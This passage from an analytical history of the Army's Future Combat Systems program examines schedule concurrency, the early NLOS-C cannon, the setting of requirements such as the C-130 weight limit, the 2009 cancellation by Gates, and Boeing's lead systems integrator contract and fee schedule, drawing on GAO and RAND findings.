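2. **February 2010:** The Army asks Congress for $678 million of production money, including money for factories. Most of the prototypes have yet to arrive.
3. **Early 2011:** The Army asks for $2.2 billion more for production at about the time of the critical design review. By the end of that fiscal year it has spent about 80 percent of its development money.
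4. **Early 2012:** The Army asks for $5.7 billion for production. The first large test of the network comes later in the year.
5. **2013:** The Pentagon decides whether to start production. Congress has by now received requests for more than $50 billion in total, almost a third of the program's projected cost.
6. **2016:** A complete brigade goes through its first operational test.

The Army would have had little development money left at the stage when expensive problems usually appear. GAO had found that development costs in weapon programs grew by 28.3 percent on average, with 19.7 points of that growth coming after the critical design review. The Army's spending plan published in 2007 would have left it $5.9 billion of its $30.6 billion at that stage. An average late overrun, 19.7 percent of the full $30.6 billion, would have been about $6 billion, roughly doubling the cost of the remaining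 work.

Concurrency also reduces the value of the tests. IDA noted that the Army planned to test and analyze in one phase, then fix and retest in the next, but the phases overlapped. Engineers would have been well into the next phase before they had results from the last one. The same problem affected the spin-outs, the early equipment for existing units. In 2009 the Army planned three back-to-back tests between July and September and a production decision in December, which left 8 to 12 weeks to study the final test. GAO pointed out that the Army had taken eight months to report on a single field test in 2008.

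Starting in fiscal year 2009, Congress barred the Pentagon from committing production funds to FCS until the Secretary of Defense had reported on the 2009 review, but it exempted the spin-outs and one of the eight manned vehicles. It also required a network demonstration before production of the main systems could begin.

### The cannon that went first

The exempted vehicle was the Non-Line-of-Sight Cannon (NLOS-C), a self-propelled gun for hitting targets its crew cannot see. Since fiscal year 2003, Congress had required the Army to plan and budget for it early. The defense appropriations act for 2008 required eight prototypes by the end of 2008 and the first production guns in the field by fiscal year 2010. The Army decided that a battalion's worth of 18 guns would satisfy the law, and planned to deliver six a year from 2010 to 2012.

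This put the cannon about five years ahead of the other manned vehicles, although it shared their chassis and needed the same armor, active protection and radios, none of which would be fully mature for several years. The factories and their special tools would not be ready either, so workers would probably have had to build the early cannons by hand. None of the 18 would have met the threshold requirements, and the Army could not have sent them to war without significant changes. It intended to use them for training.

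In December 2007 the Pentagon's acquisition chief made the 18 training guns a separate program, kept the decisions about them for himself and limited their production cost to $505.2 million in 2003 dollars, or about $28 million each. GAO welcomed the separation because it let the Pentagon obey Congress without committing to the rest of FCS. The eight prototypes were already running late, partly because subcontractors had turned to an urgent wartime order for mine-resistant trucks. The Army received two in fiscal year 2008 and expected the other six over the following two years.

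GAO worried most about what would happen after the eighteenth cannon was built. The Army was preparing plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and builders had broken ground on another in Oklahoma. Cannon production would end in 2012 and production of the other vehicles would begin in 2013, with early orders for parts to fill the gap. If the Pentagon then wanted to delay the other vehicles because they were not ready, the plants would have nothing to build. GAO wrote that keeping the plants and their workforce going "could then become an argument against an otherwise justified delay".

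An early order could plausibly commit a government to a later one in this way, but FCS never tested this because Secretary of Defense Gates announced the end of the manned vehicles in April 2009, before the Army had received any of the 18 guns. The early production money did not save the program. The program might have been harder to stop in 2012, when three plants would have been at work and approaching a gap in their orders.

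### The Army's case for speed, and for cutting capability

The Army had reasons to move quickly. Its armored vehicles were old designs, and even on the existing schedule it would have kept some of them until after 2035. The Army warned that postponing FCS would leave future soldiers to bear "the price of ill preparedness". It also claimed that developing everything together had already cut development costs by 37 percent, or $12 billion, and the time to field the equipment by about 30 percent. Those savings are relative to separate programs that nobody ran, so they are hard to check. The Army's test officials also had a reasonable argument for simulators and stand-in equipment, which gave them early information about the network and should have let them fix problems faster later.

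CBO's figures weaken the case for urgency. The Army planned to buy so few FCS vehicles each year, about 3 percent of the fleet, that they would not start to lower the fleet's average age until 2024. A year or two of extra testing would have made little difference to the average age, though the Army would have had to spend more on upgrading old vehicles.

The Army said it would not exceed the ceiling of the development contract. Program officials said they had included $5 billion in the original estimate to cover risk, and would cut capabilities if that ran out. Under the contract, the Army and Boeing listed each year the capabilities they could drop with the least harm, and moved the money to cover overruns or new work. This approach has merit, because a program that treats every requirement as fixed can only respond to trouble by spending more. Pentagon policy was also for the services to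 adjust requirements to fit their budgets.

The policy also told each service to set up a board to review such changes, but by early 2009 the Army had not done so for FCS. GAO replied that cuts would at some point take the program below an acceptable level, and that this level "appears as yet indefinable". It wrote that the Army should neither pursue FCS at any cost nor settle for whatever a fixed budget produced.

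The Army had minimum requirements, and the command representing future users said it would not accept an FCS that missed them. However, the command might have accepted individual systems that fell short if soldiers urgently needed them or if they were better than existing equipment. The Army had also been revising the requirements as the designs fell short. When it cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, its simulations suggested that it would still win with the smaller set, but it also said the cut had reduced what each brigade could do. It had changed the data and other parts of its models between simulating the larger set and the smaller one, so it could not compare the results directly and did not know how much capability it had given up.

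## The program's history: how the requirements were set

Most of the requirements that FCS engineers kept missing and the Army kept revising date from 2002 and early 2003. The fullest account of how the Army wrote them is the study it commissioned from RAND after the program was cancelled. RAND's researchers read successive versions of the requirements, unpublished briefings and the Army's own post-mortems. They interviewed officials and engineers from the Army and its contractors, mostly in 2011, and built a database to trace how each requirement changed. The study therefore documents well what the Army wrote, when, and who objected.

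The RAND report is weaker on motives. Most interviewees spoke anonymously about decisions up to a decade old, and they knew how the program had ended, so they may have remembered having more doubts than they voiced at the time. The Army's acquisition chief sponsored the report. His staff had to build what a different command asked for, so blaming the requirements may have suited him. But RAND also criticized the Army's management and contracts, which suggests that he did not steer the findings. Some of the report's authors had written about the subject before. Walter Perry and John Gordon had written up the Army's wargames in the late 1990s, and in 2007 Gordon and Peter Wilson had published a critique of flying armored brigades into battle.

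### Wargames as proof

In 1996 the Army began the Army After Next project to think about warfare some 30 years ahead. From 1997, senior officers met each year to look for problems by playing out a fictional war, usually set between 2015 and 2025. A 1998 memorandum to the Army Chief of Staff said the latest game was meant to "help surface the critical issues", and analysts recorded the issues the players raised.

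The games rested on several assumptions about the future:

- The enemy would be a well-armed state that invaded its neighbor, such as a re-armed Russia or a union of Iraq and Iran. Only one early game, set in Indonesia, involved an insurgency.
- American ground forces would have to arrive before the invader could settle into cities and hidden positions, and political leaders would be willing to send them that quickly.
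- Commanders would have an almost complete picture of the battlefield.
- Large aircraft that could take off and land vertically would carry armored vehicles behind the enemy's lines.

A game like this can explore how an army would use such aircraft, but it can't show whether anyone could build them. The Army eventually needed an aircraft that could lift about 30 tons vertically, while the Marine Corps' V-22 could lift five. Each aircraft would carry one vehicle, and a brigade would have 200 to 300 vehicles. The aircraft would also have to land within range of shoulder-fired missiles, which are hard to find before launch.

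RAND found that the games' sponsors were sometimes tempted to say the games had validated the concepts. Major General Robert Scales later wrote of a lesson the games had taught "time and time again". The Army's technical experts either had no part in the discussion or raised objections that had no effect, and the Army had too few analysts to test the ideas properly. The Pentagon shared the Army's optimism. Its vision for 2010 promised much the same superiority in information, and few people in the military disputed it.

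### A promise made in public

In a 1999 speech, General Shinseki, the Army's Chief of Staff, promised the ability to send a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours. The figure came from his office. RAND found no study that recommended it, and several former officials said that nobody had validated it before the speech or soon after. Other RAND researchers concluded in 2001 that the Air Force's large transport jets could not move a brigade of vehicles about as light as those planned for FCS that fast, and the Congressional Budget Office reached the same conclusion about FCS in 2009. Before Milestone B, the Army itself found that sending light vehicles from Washington State to Afghanistan was significantly faster by sea than by air.

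Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts earlier. If each plane carries one vehicle, a brigade with 300 vehicles needs a landing about every 19 minutes for four days, without counting flights for fuel, ammunition or the other soldiers.

Officials repeated promises like this to Congress and the public. Some people RAND interviewed complained of a "propaganda campaign" that promised more than the engineers could deliver and made it hard for program officials to back down or for the Army's requirement writers to relax their demands. Support from the top also got a very large program started quickly. But a middle-ranking official who wanted a slower deployment would have had to contradict the Chief of Staff's best-known promise.

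The Army dropped the 96-hour goal in 2005, two years after Shinseki retired. This made little difference, because the goal had already shaped other requirements, above all the weight of the vehicles. A public promise can do most of its harm this way, since by the time officials withdraw it, engineers have spent years on designs based on it.

### Thirteen months of drafting

DARPA and the Army had planned to narrow the four competing industry teams to three in 2002 and two in 2003, and to build prototypes of both remaining designs before Milestone B in 2006. The teams had a good deal of freedom. One proposed 16-ton manned vehicles, a mixture of manned and unmanned nine-ton vehicles, and six-ton unmanned scouts. Less than a week before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Army decided to bring Milestone B forward by three years, which halved the time for developing the concept and writing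 the requirements.

The Training and Doctrine Command, which represents the future users of Army equipment, was responsible for writing the requirements. In January 2002 it set up the Unit of Action Maneuver Battle Lab at Fort Knox, with staff from 12 of the Army's specialist schools and centers. The Battle Lab started drafting in March. By mid-July it had 172 pages with more than 550 requirements, the largest set the Army had ever written. The Pentagon's joint requirements board approved the final version in April 2003, a month before Milestone B.

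Most of the technical analysis went undone in that time. Some of the Battle Lab's staff worried about this, but they were counting on DARPA, which had little experience of analyzing requirements. As a result, the Army did not thoroughly analyze many of its most important requirements until after it had approved them and started full development. Engineers began designing some systems before they knew exactly what the Army wanted. A 2009 Army briefing said the program had "rushed to failure".

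The shorter schedule also changed the risks the Army was taking. The original ideas concerned the world of about 2025, which gave the technology decades to mature, so the main risk was preparing for the wrong war. By 2003 the Army planned to have its first FCS battalion ready in 2010. This added a high technical risk, and the Army had not adapted the concept to the wars it was likely to fight sooner.

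The formal check on whether the Army needed FCS tested almost nothing. The Army published its analysis of the need in April 2002, after circulating drafts of its proposed solution for more than two years. The analysts compared existing brigades with the imagined FCS brigade and recorded the differences as deficiencies, so any sufficiently ambitious idea would have passed.

### Too little detail and too much

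The approved document had 560 requirements, and 170 of them gave only an objective, with no threshold. RAND attributes this to immature technology, which the requirements writers did not understand well enough to choose a number. The largest group, 58 of the 170, came under "agility and versatility", which mostly concerned the network. Leaving a threshold blank was more honest than inventing one, but engineers could not tell when a design was good enough.

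The Army supplied thresholds for these requirements in 2005, two years into development. Supplying them accounted for 46 percent of the 373 substantial changes that RAND counted through 2008. Another 84 changes lowered a requirement, and about a third of those reductions also concerned agility and versatility.

The vehicles had the opposite problem. The Army's branches, such as armor, intelligence and the chemical corps, each have a school that is expert in its own field. The schools sent their demands to the Battle Lab, which usually copied them straight into the document. As a result, a manned combat vehicle had to do all of the following, and still fit into a C-130:

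- run silently on batteries for eight hours
- withstand the electromagnetic pulse, blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear weapon
- protect its crew from chemical, biological or radiological attack for six hours without masks
- make at least 4.1 gallons of clean water a day for each soldier
- charge the infantry's electronic equipment

Each requirement probably made sense to the branch that wrote it, but RAND judged that the requirements were impossible to meet together and that it was unclear how some of them helped the brigade.

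This much detail also removed the main advantage of designing a whole brigade at once. If the Army requires the brigade to detect poison gas, engineers can put detectors on a few drones, but if it requires every vehicle to detect gas, each one must carry the weight of a detector, however good the drones are. Most FCS requirements were of the second type. Only 33 were in the top two of the document's four priority levels, and officials found the levels of little use because the requirements depended so closely on one another.

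Changing a requirement usually took between six and 18 months. At one point engineers on the manned vehicles had proposed 147 changes, and the Army had approved 17. In one case, ammunition makers had to ensure that 40-millimeter rounds would still work after the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion. They considered this unreasonable and got an exemption six years after the Army wrote the requirement. The Battle Lab could overrule the schools on most points, but it often lacked the expertise to do so. The general in charge of FCS also had the same rank as the generals who ran the branches.

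Much of this evidence comes from engineers and managers who had wanted requirements relaxed. The requirement writers feared that one concession would lead to others, causing more delay and leaving a weaker brigade, an understandable fear in a program this large. RAND could not establish how often they refused such requests or under what circumstances.

GAO had complained for years that the FCS requirements were unstable. RAND agreed about the detailed requirements but thought that a few top-level ones were too stable, an equally serious problem. The clearest example is the requirement that the vehicles travel in a C-130.

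### The C-130 and the 20-ton limit

In the wargames, the C-130 had stood in for the vertical-lift aircraft that did not yet exist. Shinseki's 1999 speech called for vehicles that could fit a "C-130-like profile". In January 2000 the program manager told companies that fitting this profile was the only requirement they could not trade against others. DARPA then added a second such requirement, that the vehicles weigh less than 20 tons when ready to fight. In 2002 the Army cut funding for the new aircraft from its long-term plans, which left the C-130 as the only way to fly FCS vehicles onto short, rough airstrips near the fighting.

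The Army later set the limit at 19 tons, or 38,000 pounds. While it was still settling the requirement, transport specialists gave at least four warnings:

- **June 2002:** The military's transportation engineering agency reported that the most common models of C-130, with their armor on and making an assault landing, could carry at most 36,000 pounds. With the usual reserve of fuel, the maximum was 34,000.
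- **August 2002:** The agency advised planners to expect a vehicle to gain 25 percent in weight over its life, as earlier Army vehicles had. If a 38,000-pound vehicle gained half that much, the C-130 carrying it could fly only 30 nautical miles.
- **September 2002:** A Boeing study recommended a limit of 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on where the plane could refuel, for a flight of 1,000 nautical miles.
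- **April 2003:** The agency noted that the contractors' own estimates started at 22.5 tons for partly disassembled vehicles, which no C-130 could carry.

The Army responded by reducing the range it required of the plane, from 750 nautical miles in an August 2002 draft to 500 in a January 2003 version and 250 in the approved document.

Some officials later said that nobody had taken the C-130 requirement literally. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the program from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the C-130 was a "design constraint to keep the weight down" and that the vehicles were never meant to fly in one, at least not in one piece. Most such statements date from 2005 or later, when the vehicles were already too heavy, so some of them may be excuses. But in January 2000 an Army research official had called the C-130 "an excellent way" to keep size and weight manageable, so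 limiting weight was at least part of the motive.

Setting a difficult target can make engineers inventive, but it works badly when the target is also a minimum the program must meet and others are making plans that depend on it. One former FCS engineer called hoped-for capabilities "desirements" and wanted the Army to keep them separate from requirements. Years into the program, some Army officials still insisted that they needed to fly the vehicles in C-130s.

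The requirement was hard to drop because much of the plan depended on it. Every version of the Army's plan for how the brigade would fight listed C-130 transport among six key assumptions. Without it, the Army could not land armored units behind the enemy or use enough airstrips to come close to the 96-hour goal. The Army therefore kept the 19-ton requirement but applied it only to a vehicle's "essential combat configuration", the condition in which it would fly. Over the next few years, the Army removed more and more from that configuration.

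| | Plans of 2002 and 2003 | Plans of 2005 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tank | Three-quarters | One-quarter |
| Ammunition | Full fighting load | Enough for limited defense |
| People on board | Crew and passengers | Operating crew only |
| Protection against heavy machine guns | Built in | Extra armor allowed, fitted after landing |
| Time to become fully ready for combat | 30 minutes | Four to six hours |

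On paper, the vehicles could still travel by C-130, but crews would need up to six hours after landing to add armor, fuel and ammunition. They would therefore have to land at least six hours away from the enemy, which ruled out the surprise landings that had been a main reason for using the C-130. The Army dropped the phrase "fight on arrival" from the last version of the plan.

Meanwhile, engineers were designing for 24 tons fully loaded, then 27.4, then 30, but none of these figures appeared in the approved requirements. In November 2007 the Training and Doctrine Command recommended replacing the C-130 requirement with a requirement that three vehicles fit in the larger C-17. That change was still a draft when the program ended, so the official limit remained 19 tons.

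### Intelligence good enough to replace armor

The light vehicles depended on a second requirement, that crews know enough about the enemy to avoid being hit. Army officials told RAND that they had never expected perfect intelligence, and the plan accepted some uncertainty. But its 2002 version called for a shared picture of the battlefield with "no appreciable difference" from reality.

The Army divided fusion, its term for combining sensor reports, into levels. Suppose two drones and a ground sensor each report a truck. At level 1, software works out that all three have seen the same truck. At level 2, it groups that truck with others nearby and shows them to commanders as an enemy supply company. At the higher levels, it helps commanders judge what the company will do next.

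The 2003 requirements called for data fusion at all levels up to 4, with software handling everything through level 2 without a soldier's involvement. Level 2 was the lowest level that could produce the shared picture. Over the next several years the Army cut the requirement to levels 0 and 1 because its specialists judged automatic fusion above level 1 technically infeasible. Soldiers would then have to interpret far more of the data themselves, and the network would have to carry more of it.

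The Army had also required FCS to use the JTRS radios and WIN-T for its network, so Boeing could not easily choose a less capable radio that might have been ready sooner. The three programs had written their requirements separately, and some conflicted. For example, the temperature range specified for the vehicle radio was much narrower than the one FCS needed.

The requirement writers had doubts about trading armor for information. Army and industry teams modeled the trade between 2000 and 2002 and found that the network would always fail in some situations. The writers therefore asked for more armor as insurance, which helped push the vehicles past 19 tons. Their caution was sensible, but it left the Army without a good reason to expect a 19-ton vehicle, because a vehicle could be that light only if its crew could rely on the network.

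The Defense Intelligence Agency raised a different objection in its comments on the 2005 requirements. It said the Army seemed to assume that a force able to find tanks could also find insurgents hiding among civilians, and that relying so heavily on information created an "insatiable and unrealistic requirement" for detailed real-time intelligence. The Battle Lab replied that the review covered only the top-level requirements, and that it was not assuming FCS would detect every threat. This was a weak answer, because any threat FCS missed would endanger crews in light vehicles.

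### Iraq and Afghanistan

American forces invaded Iraq two months before Milestone B, and insurgents with roadside bombs soon became the main threat to American soldiers. The Army had partly foreseen this kind of war in its 2002 plan, which described enemies who mixed with the local population and attacked from close by. But planners had designed the brigade for major wars and believed its "inherent versatility" would let it handle smaller ones.

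The requirements changed little in response. Between 2003 and 2006 the Army made 19 unclassified changes to the crew protection requirements for the manned vehicles. Ten concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, energy weapons or electronic targeting, which insurgents did not have. Only one dealt with improvised weapons, such as Molotov cocktails, and it made protection against them desirable but not compulsory. The count leaves out the Army's change to its requirement on mines and roadside bombs, because the details are classified.

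The most important response came from outside the requirements process. General George Casey, who had served in Iraq and became Army Chief of Staff in 2007, was reportedly unhappy with the vehicles' protection. In 2008 he directed engineers to start work on a V-shaped plate that soldiers could bolt under the hull to deflect a blast. The plate added several tons. By then the Army had ordered thousands of mine-resistant trucks, known as MRAPs, with V-shaped hulls. Casey told a Senate committee in May 2009 that the original FCS vehicle, with a flat bottom 18 inches from the ground, "was clearly not survivable in this environment".

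RAND thought it somewhat unfair to criticize a force designed for tank battles as weak against roadside bombs, which few people in the military had expected to become so dominant. The designs were also meant to serve for decades, and a war between states could still have broken out in that time. But the Army had promised a brigade that would dominate in every kind of war, and it did not revise the concept when one of those wars proved it wrong.

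### What Gates said

Secretary of Defense Gates (2009), in *SecDef Budget Statement*, gave his reasons on April 6, 2009, as the last of six program decisions under the heading of acquisition reform:

- He saw significant unanswered questions about the design strategy for the vehicles.
- The vehicles relied on information to make up for thinner armor, and in his view did not "adequately reflect the lessons of counterinsurgency and close quarters combat".
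- The program had no role for the MRAPs, on which the Pentagon had recently spent $25 billion.
- The contract's fees gave the government little leverage to keep costs down.
- The vehicles would cost more than $87 billion, and he wanted more confidence in the strategy, requirements and technology before going on.

Gates kept the program's spin-outs and wanted to give them to all combat brigades sooner than planned. He also wanted the Army to rethink the requirements, start a new vehicle program with competitive bids, and get it right "even at the cost of delay". In a later speech, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Gates address focuses on family, future, funding*, he said that the vehicles still rested on the "same basic assumptions" as nine years earlier. Inside Defense reported that he called the cancellation the last and "toughest" of his budget decisions.

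### Why the program collapsed

Unready technology explains why FCS could not meet its requirements, but it does not fully explain the cancellation. In June 2003, before roadside bombs had changed the Army's view of armor, the lightest manned vehicle already weighed 21.5 tons when configured for air transport. The software and radios also fell short, for reasons unrelated to Iraq. But the Pentagon could have given FCS more time, as it had twice before. And if readiness had been the only consideration, the network would have been at least as strong a candidate for cancellation as the vehicles, since it included two of the four critical technologies still below TRL 6.

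The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan help to explain why Gates chose to cancel the vehicles. Even an FCS vehicle that met every 2003 requirement would have had light armor and a flat bottom. Without the wars, the Army might have argued that a 27-ton vehicle was still a useful replacement for its aging fleet, even if it did not fit in a C-130. Soldiers' experience with roadside bombs made that argument very hard to defend.

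The Army's acquisition chief wrote that the program cuts in the 2007 restructuring were "strictly budget driven" and did not reflect poor work by the contractors. Congress had cut $823 million from the program over three budget years. FCS officials described to RAND a "death spiral" in which critical audits led to budget cuts, which caused delays, which led to more critical audits.

This argument has some merit, because cuts in the middle of a tightly linked program disrupt more than their size suggests. But the $823 million was less than 3 percent of the $30.6 billion that the Army planned to spend on development. Congress also had reasons for the cuts. In 2004 it removed money for overhead and reserves from the Army's request, and it found similar items in the next request. The cuts may have delayed the vehicles, but they did not cause the vehicles' excess weight.

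Gates said he would have made virtually all of his decisions regardless of the size of the defense budget. A secretary cutting popular programs has an obvious reason to say so, but his plan for the FCS money supports the claim. Government Executive's *Defense chief to tap Army modernization funds for new vehicle program* (2009) reported that he pledged to spend the money planned for the FCS vehicles on starting their replacement. Cost still mattered, because the $87 billion price made him unwilling to continue on uncertain evidence.

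New leadership mostly explains the timing of Gates's decision. Shinseki, the program's founder, retired a month after Milestone B, and FCS continued for six years under his successors. Gates had run the Pentagon for more than two years before he acted, in the first budget of a new president. The president agreed to the decision, though Gates said that nobody outside the department had directed his choices on individual programs. A different secretary might have waited for the formal review due later that year, but he would have faced the same overweight vehicles and unfinished radios.

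The most plausible account is that FCS missed its requirements because its technology wasn't ready, and that the wars then removed the best argument for accepting a vehicle that fell short. The Army contributed to both problems in setting the requirements, because it promised performance that no one had yet analyzed and kept the central concept as evidence against it grew.

### What RAND thought the Army got right

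RAND called the Army's intent "largely correct" and pointed to several successes. The Army had started from what a whole brigade should be able to do instead of designing each vehicle separately. Its plan for how the brigade would fight gave everyone a common reference, and many interviewees recommended it as a model. The Battle Lab had brought 12 branches that normally worked apart into one organization. Over the years, the requirements also became more consistent with one another as engineers and requirement writers learned to work together.

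The evidence fits the judgment if "the intent" means designing a unit's equipment together around a network, though the Army was still pursuing that goal when it paid for the study. If it means flying light armored brigades into battle within days and protecting them mainly with information, the study's own chapters on the requirements make a strong case against the judgment.

RAND also suggested ways the Army could pursue the same goal with less risk. It could design a company before a brigade, and have independent teams challenge the requirements well before Milestone B. It could also write ambitious requirements so that partial success is still useful. For example, a radio with half the intended range would still have some value, but a vehicle slightly too heavy for its plane could not be airlifted.

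Robinson (2009) reported in *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS* that the June memorandum replaced the single FCS program with several smaller ones. Douglas Bush, who followed FCS as a congressional staff member and later became the Army's acquisition chief, defended the idea of the network in The National Interest's *This Failed Combat Program Is Still Transforming the U.S. Army*. He said the Army now builds the network through many separate programs, using much commercial technology, and works out afterwards how to fit vehicles into it. If one part is late, the Army can bring in something else.

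## Contracts and oversight: who checked the work

FCS spent almost six years in full development with immature technology and a weight limit its vehicles could not meet. Boeing ran the program day to day, and the Army officials who supervised Boeing also took part in its decisions. Therefore, it was mostly people outside the program, in the Pentagon, on review teams and in Congress, who had to ask whether FCS should continue.

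### Why the Army hired an integrator

The Army normally hires a prime contractor for one vehicle or one radio, and an Army program office manages the contract. FCS would have needed several such offices. According to a June 2007 GAO report, Army leaders saw three obstacles to this approach. The Army's branches had a poor record of coordinating their equipment, its engineers knew armored vehicles much better than software and networks, and it had too few engineers. The Pentagon's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002, and much of the loss was in acquisition.

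The schedule left the Army too little time to hire the staff it needed. RAND reports that the Army expected to need 12 to 24 months to staff a program office, if it could do so at all, and the first program milestone came 16 months after the contract. Boeing and its partner SAIC could recruit faster and would not lose employees to wartime duties. The Army made them lead systems integrator, with Boeing holding the contract and SAIC working under Boeing.

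Hiring the integrator did not end the shortage. On the team developing the network, the integrator had 28 people for every Army representative. On the manned vehicles team, where the Army had more expertise, the ratio was about 15 to one. Both ratios overstate the Army's own staffing, because it counted its support contractors as Army representatives. The Army was less able to check the network than to check the vehicles, which depended on the network.

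The Army also wanted to make development profitable in itself, for a company it would not have to keep for production. Its leaders thought that contractors earned most of their profit in production and so gave development less than their best effort. But GAO reported that by March 2008 the Army had decided to use Boeing for the early production of the spin-outs, the cannons and the first three sets of the main FCS equipment. Boeing then had a direct interest in FCS reaching production, and the Army lost a main reason for separating the two stages.

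### What Boeing controlled

The Army wanted Boeing as a partner as well as a supplier. Joint teams of Army and Boeing staff ran every part of the program and decided by consensus, passing disagreements up to higher joint teams. The 2002 invitation to bid gave the integrator total responsibility for making the systems work together, but reserved to the government "the right to participate as a full partner in all program decisions". RAND called this structure somewhat contradictory. The Army's involvement diluted Boeing's responsibility for the results, and an official who had helped make a decision was in a poor position to criticize it later.

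David Walker, the head of GAO, warned in Government Executive's *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (2007) that the government could become "increasingly invested in the results of shared decisions". He contrasted FCS with Deepwater, the Coast Guard's program to replace its ships and aircraft. There, the Coast Guard had kept too much distance and had not held its integrator accountable for getting suppliers to compete.

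Boeing's role in FCS covered four kinds of work:

- **Requirements:** The Army wrote the requirements for the brigade. Boeing then worked with the Army to turn them into specifications for each system, and to revise them when a design fell short. The two worked together on letting the manned vehicles grow from 24 tons to as much as 29.
- **Subcontractors:** Boeing ran the competitions for the main subcontracts, and the Army took part and could veto the choice. The Army even helped to choose the maker of the active protection system, four tiers down. Losing companies could not use the normal process for protesting a government award, because Boeing or another company had made it.
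- **Testing:** Boeing and the Army jointly led the organization that planned and managed the tests.
- **Software:** Boeing wrote the System of Systems Common Operating Environment, which was to work like an operating system for the whole brigade. A separate Boeing unit won the subcontract for the software that would present information to soldiers.

The subcontracting arrangement had advantages. GAO credited the Army with getting more competition and a clearer view of lower-tier subcontractors than it would have had in an ordinary program, and with making the manned vehicles share sensors and engines.

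The software work created the clearest conflict of interest. Boeing was supposed to advise the Army on what to buy and from whom, and in late 2003 its software work was worth about $1.3 billion. Every FCS system had to connect to that software, so Boeing would have to help judge whether a failed connection was its own fault or another company's. RAND also cites evidence that Boeing gave subcontractors performance requirements lower than those in its own contract. RAND could not tell how much this mattered, since the program ended before anyone had fully tested the prototypes. Some subcontractors had competed with Boeing for the integrator's job and worried about letting it see their proprietary data.

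The Army's first agreement with Boeing for full development allowed Boeing and SAIC to compete for subcontracts if they adopted certain safeguards. The contract that replaced it banned both companies from competing for new subcontracts but let Boeing keep the software work it already had.

### From an "other transaction" to a standard contract

The first agreement was an "other transaction", a form that Congress had created to attract small, innovative companies unwilling to deal with the government's procurement rules. The parties can negotiate most of the terms. RAND thought this sensible in 2000, when four teams were exploring designs and each received $10 million from the government. In 2003 the Army used the same form for a development program worth about $14.8 billion, run by one of the largest defense contractors in the country.

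In March 2005, Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for FCS, objected to the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Army to Revise Boeing Program* reported his argument that it lacked legal protections against fraud and overcharging, and that Congress had meant such agreements for small projects. A Boeing executive and an Air Force official had recently been sentenced to prison in a scandal over Boeing's plan to lease tanker aircraft to the Air Force. Army Secretary Francis Harvey said in Nextgov's *Fuss about Future Combat Systems* (2005) that he did not think McCain was using FCS to retaliate against Boeing. By then the Army had agreed to switch to a standard contract, which took effect that September.

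Replacing the first agreement probably mattered less than the dispute suggested. The Army had already written many of the standard protections into it, and an official of the Institute for Defense Analyses told Congress that it gave the Army enough information and authority to control Boeing. The important changes were the ban on new subcontracts and a fee that depended more on incentives, and the Army could have made both without replacing the agreement. Government staff told RAND that the relationship became more formal and less flexible, which was partly what the critics wanted.

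### Paying for events

Under both versions, the Army repaid Boeing's allowable costs and added a fee of up to 15 percent. Boeing had to give its best efforts but did not have to deliver a working brigade. Research contracts usually work this way because few companies would promise a fixed result from unproven technology. Under the standard contract, the Army expected costs of $15.2 billion and a fee of up to $2.3 billion, half of it fixed and half paid as an incentive.

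The fee was generous for the work Boeing and SAIC did themselves, because the Army calculated it on the whole contract, including money that passed through to subcontractors. Over both agreements, the two companies would do about $8.7 billion of the work and could earn a fee of $2.7 billion, or roughly 30 percent. An analysis within the Office of the Secretary of Defense found this high compared with other large programs.

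The table groups the fee schedule that GAO published. The last column is a running total.

| Fiscal years | Main event | Incentive fee ($ million) | Fixed fee ($ million) | Share of total fee available so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Progress review before the preliminary design review | 101.1 | 373.1 | 21% |
| 2008 | First engineering maturity review | 125.2 | 168.0 | 34% |
| 2009 | Preliminary design review | 255.3 | 160.6 | 52% |
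| 2010 | Second engineering maturity review | 145.3 | 148.4 | 65% |
| 2011 | Critical design review | 317.8 | 129.1 | 84% |
| 2012–2015 | Four later events, through final verification | 199.1 | 154.7 | 100% |

Boeing could therefore earn 84 percent of its fee before the Army had tested the prototypes together as a brigade. The Army did this deliberately because its officials wanted a fast start, and they told GAO that contractors on earlier programs had put too little into planning. But this arrangement would have left only about $200 million of incentive money for the years when expensive problems usually appear.

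The incentive had three parts, and RAND found weaknesses in all of them:

- **Performance, half of the incentive:** Boeing earned this by completing program events such as design reviews, which the Army was already paying it to do. For an event worth about $100 million, Boeing had to update its analysis of how well the brigade would fight. The criteria did not say how good the result had to be.
- **Cost, a quarter:** This had little to do with what Boeing was spending. Boeing had to produce a plan for containing the equipment's lifetime costs, and its own estimate of the price of a brigade's equipment had to fall along an agreed path. Boeing lost nothing if the estimate later proved too low. When the Army negotiated the price of the first cannon prototypes, it was significantly higher than the estimates had suggested.
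- **Schedule, a quarter:** Boeing had to finish each event within about 90 days of the planned date. The Army reset the dates each time it restructured the program, and Boeing earned nothing extra for finishing early.

Boeing earned all the fee available before the 2009 cancellation. When the Army added systems and years to the program in 2004, it accepted responsibility for the higher cost and later dates, so it judged Boeing against the new plan and paid in full. The full payment is therefore not evidence that Boeing performed badly or that the Army was careless.

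GAO wanted the Army to tie the fee more closely to demonstrations of the equipment. RAND doubted this would work. The Army controlled the brigade's organization and tactics, other programs were building the radios, and the requirements kept changing, so Boeing could always blame a failure on something outside its control. RAND preferred a fixed fee, or one that officials set by judgment afterward. Its argument is convincing for the brigade as a whole but weaker for the software that Boeing wrote itself, for which the Army could have withheld payment until tests showed that it worked.

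### General Yakovac's defense

Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who helped design the arrangement, gave its fullest defense. He headed the Army office responsible for FCS when the Army took the program over from DARPA in 2003, and he later became military deputy to the Army's acquisition chief. After retiring, he argued in *Early Lessons Learned from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program (FCS)* (Yakovac 2007) that the integrator was the right choice and that the program was "on-cost and within schedule".

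He argued that the requirements had decided the matter, not the shortage of staff, because no ordinary contract could cover so many systems that had to work as one. He also insisted that the Army alone was responsible for the requirements document, and that Boeing built little for FCS without winning a competition.

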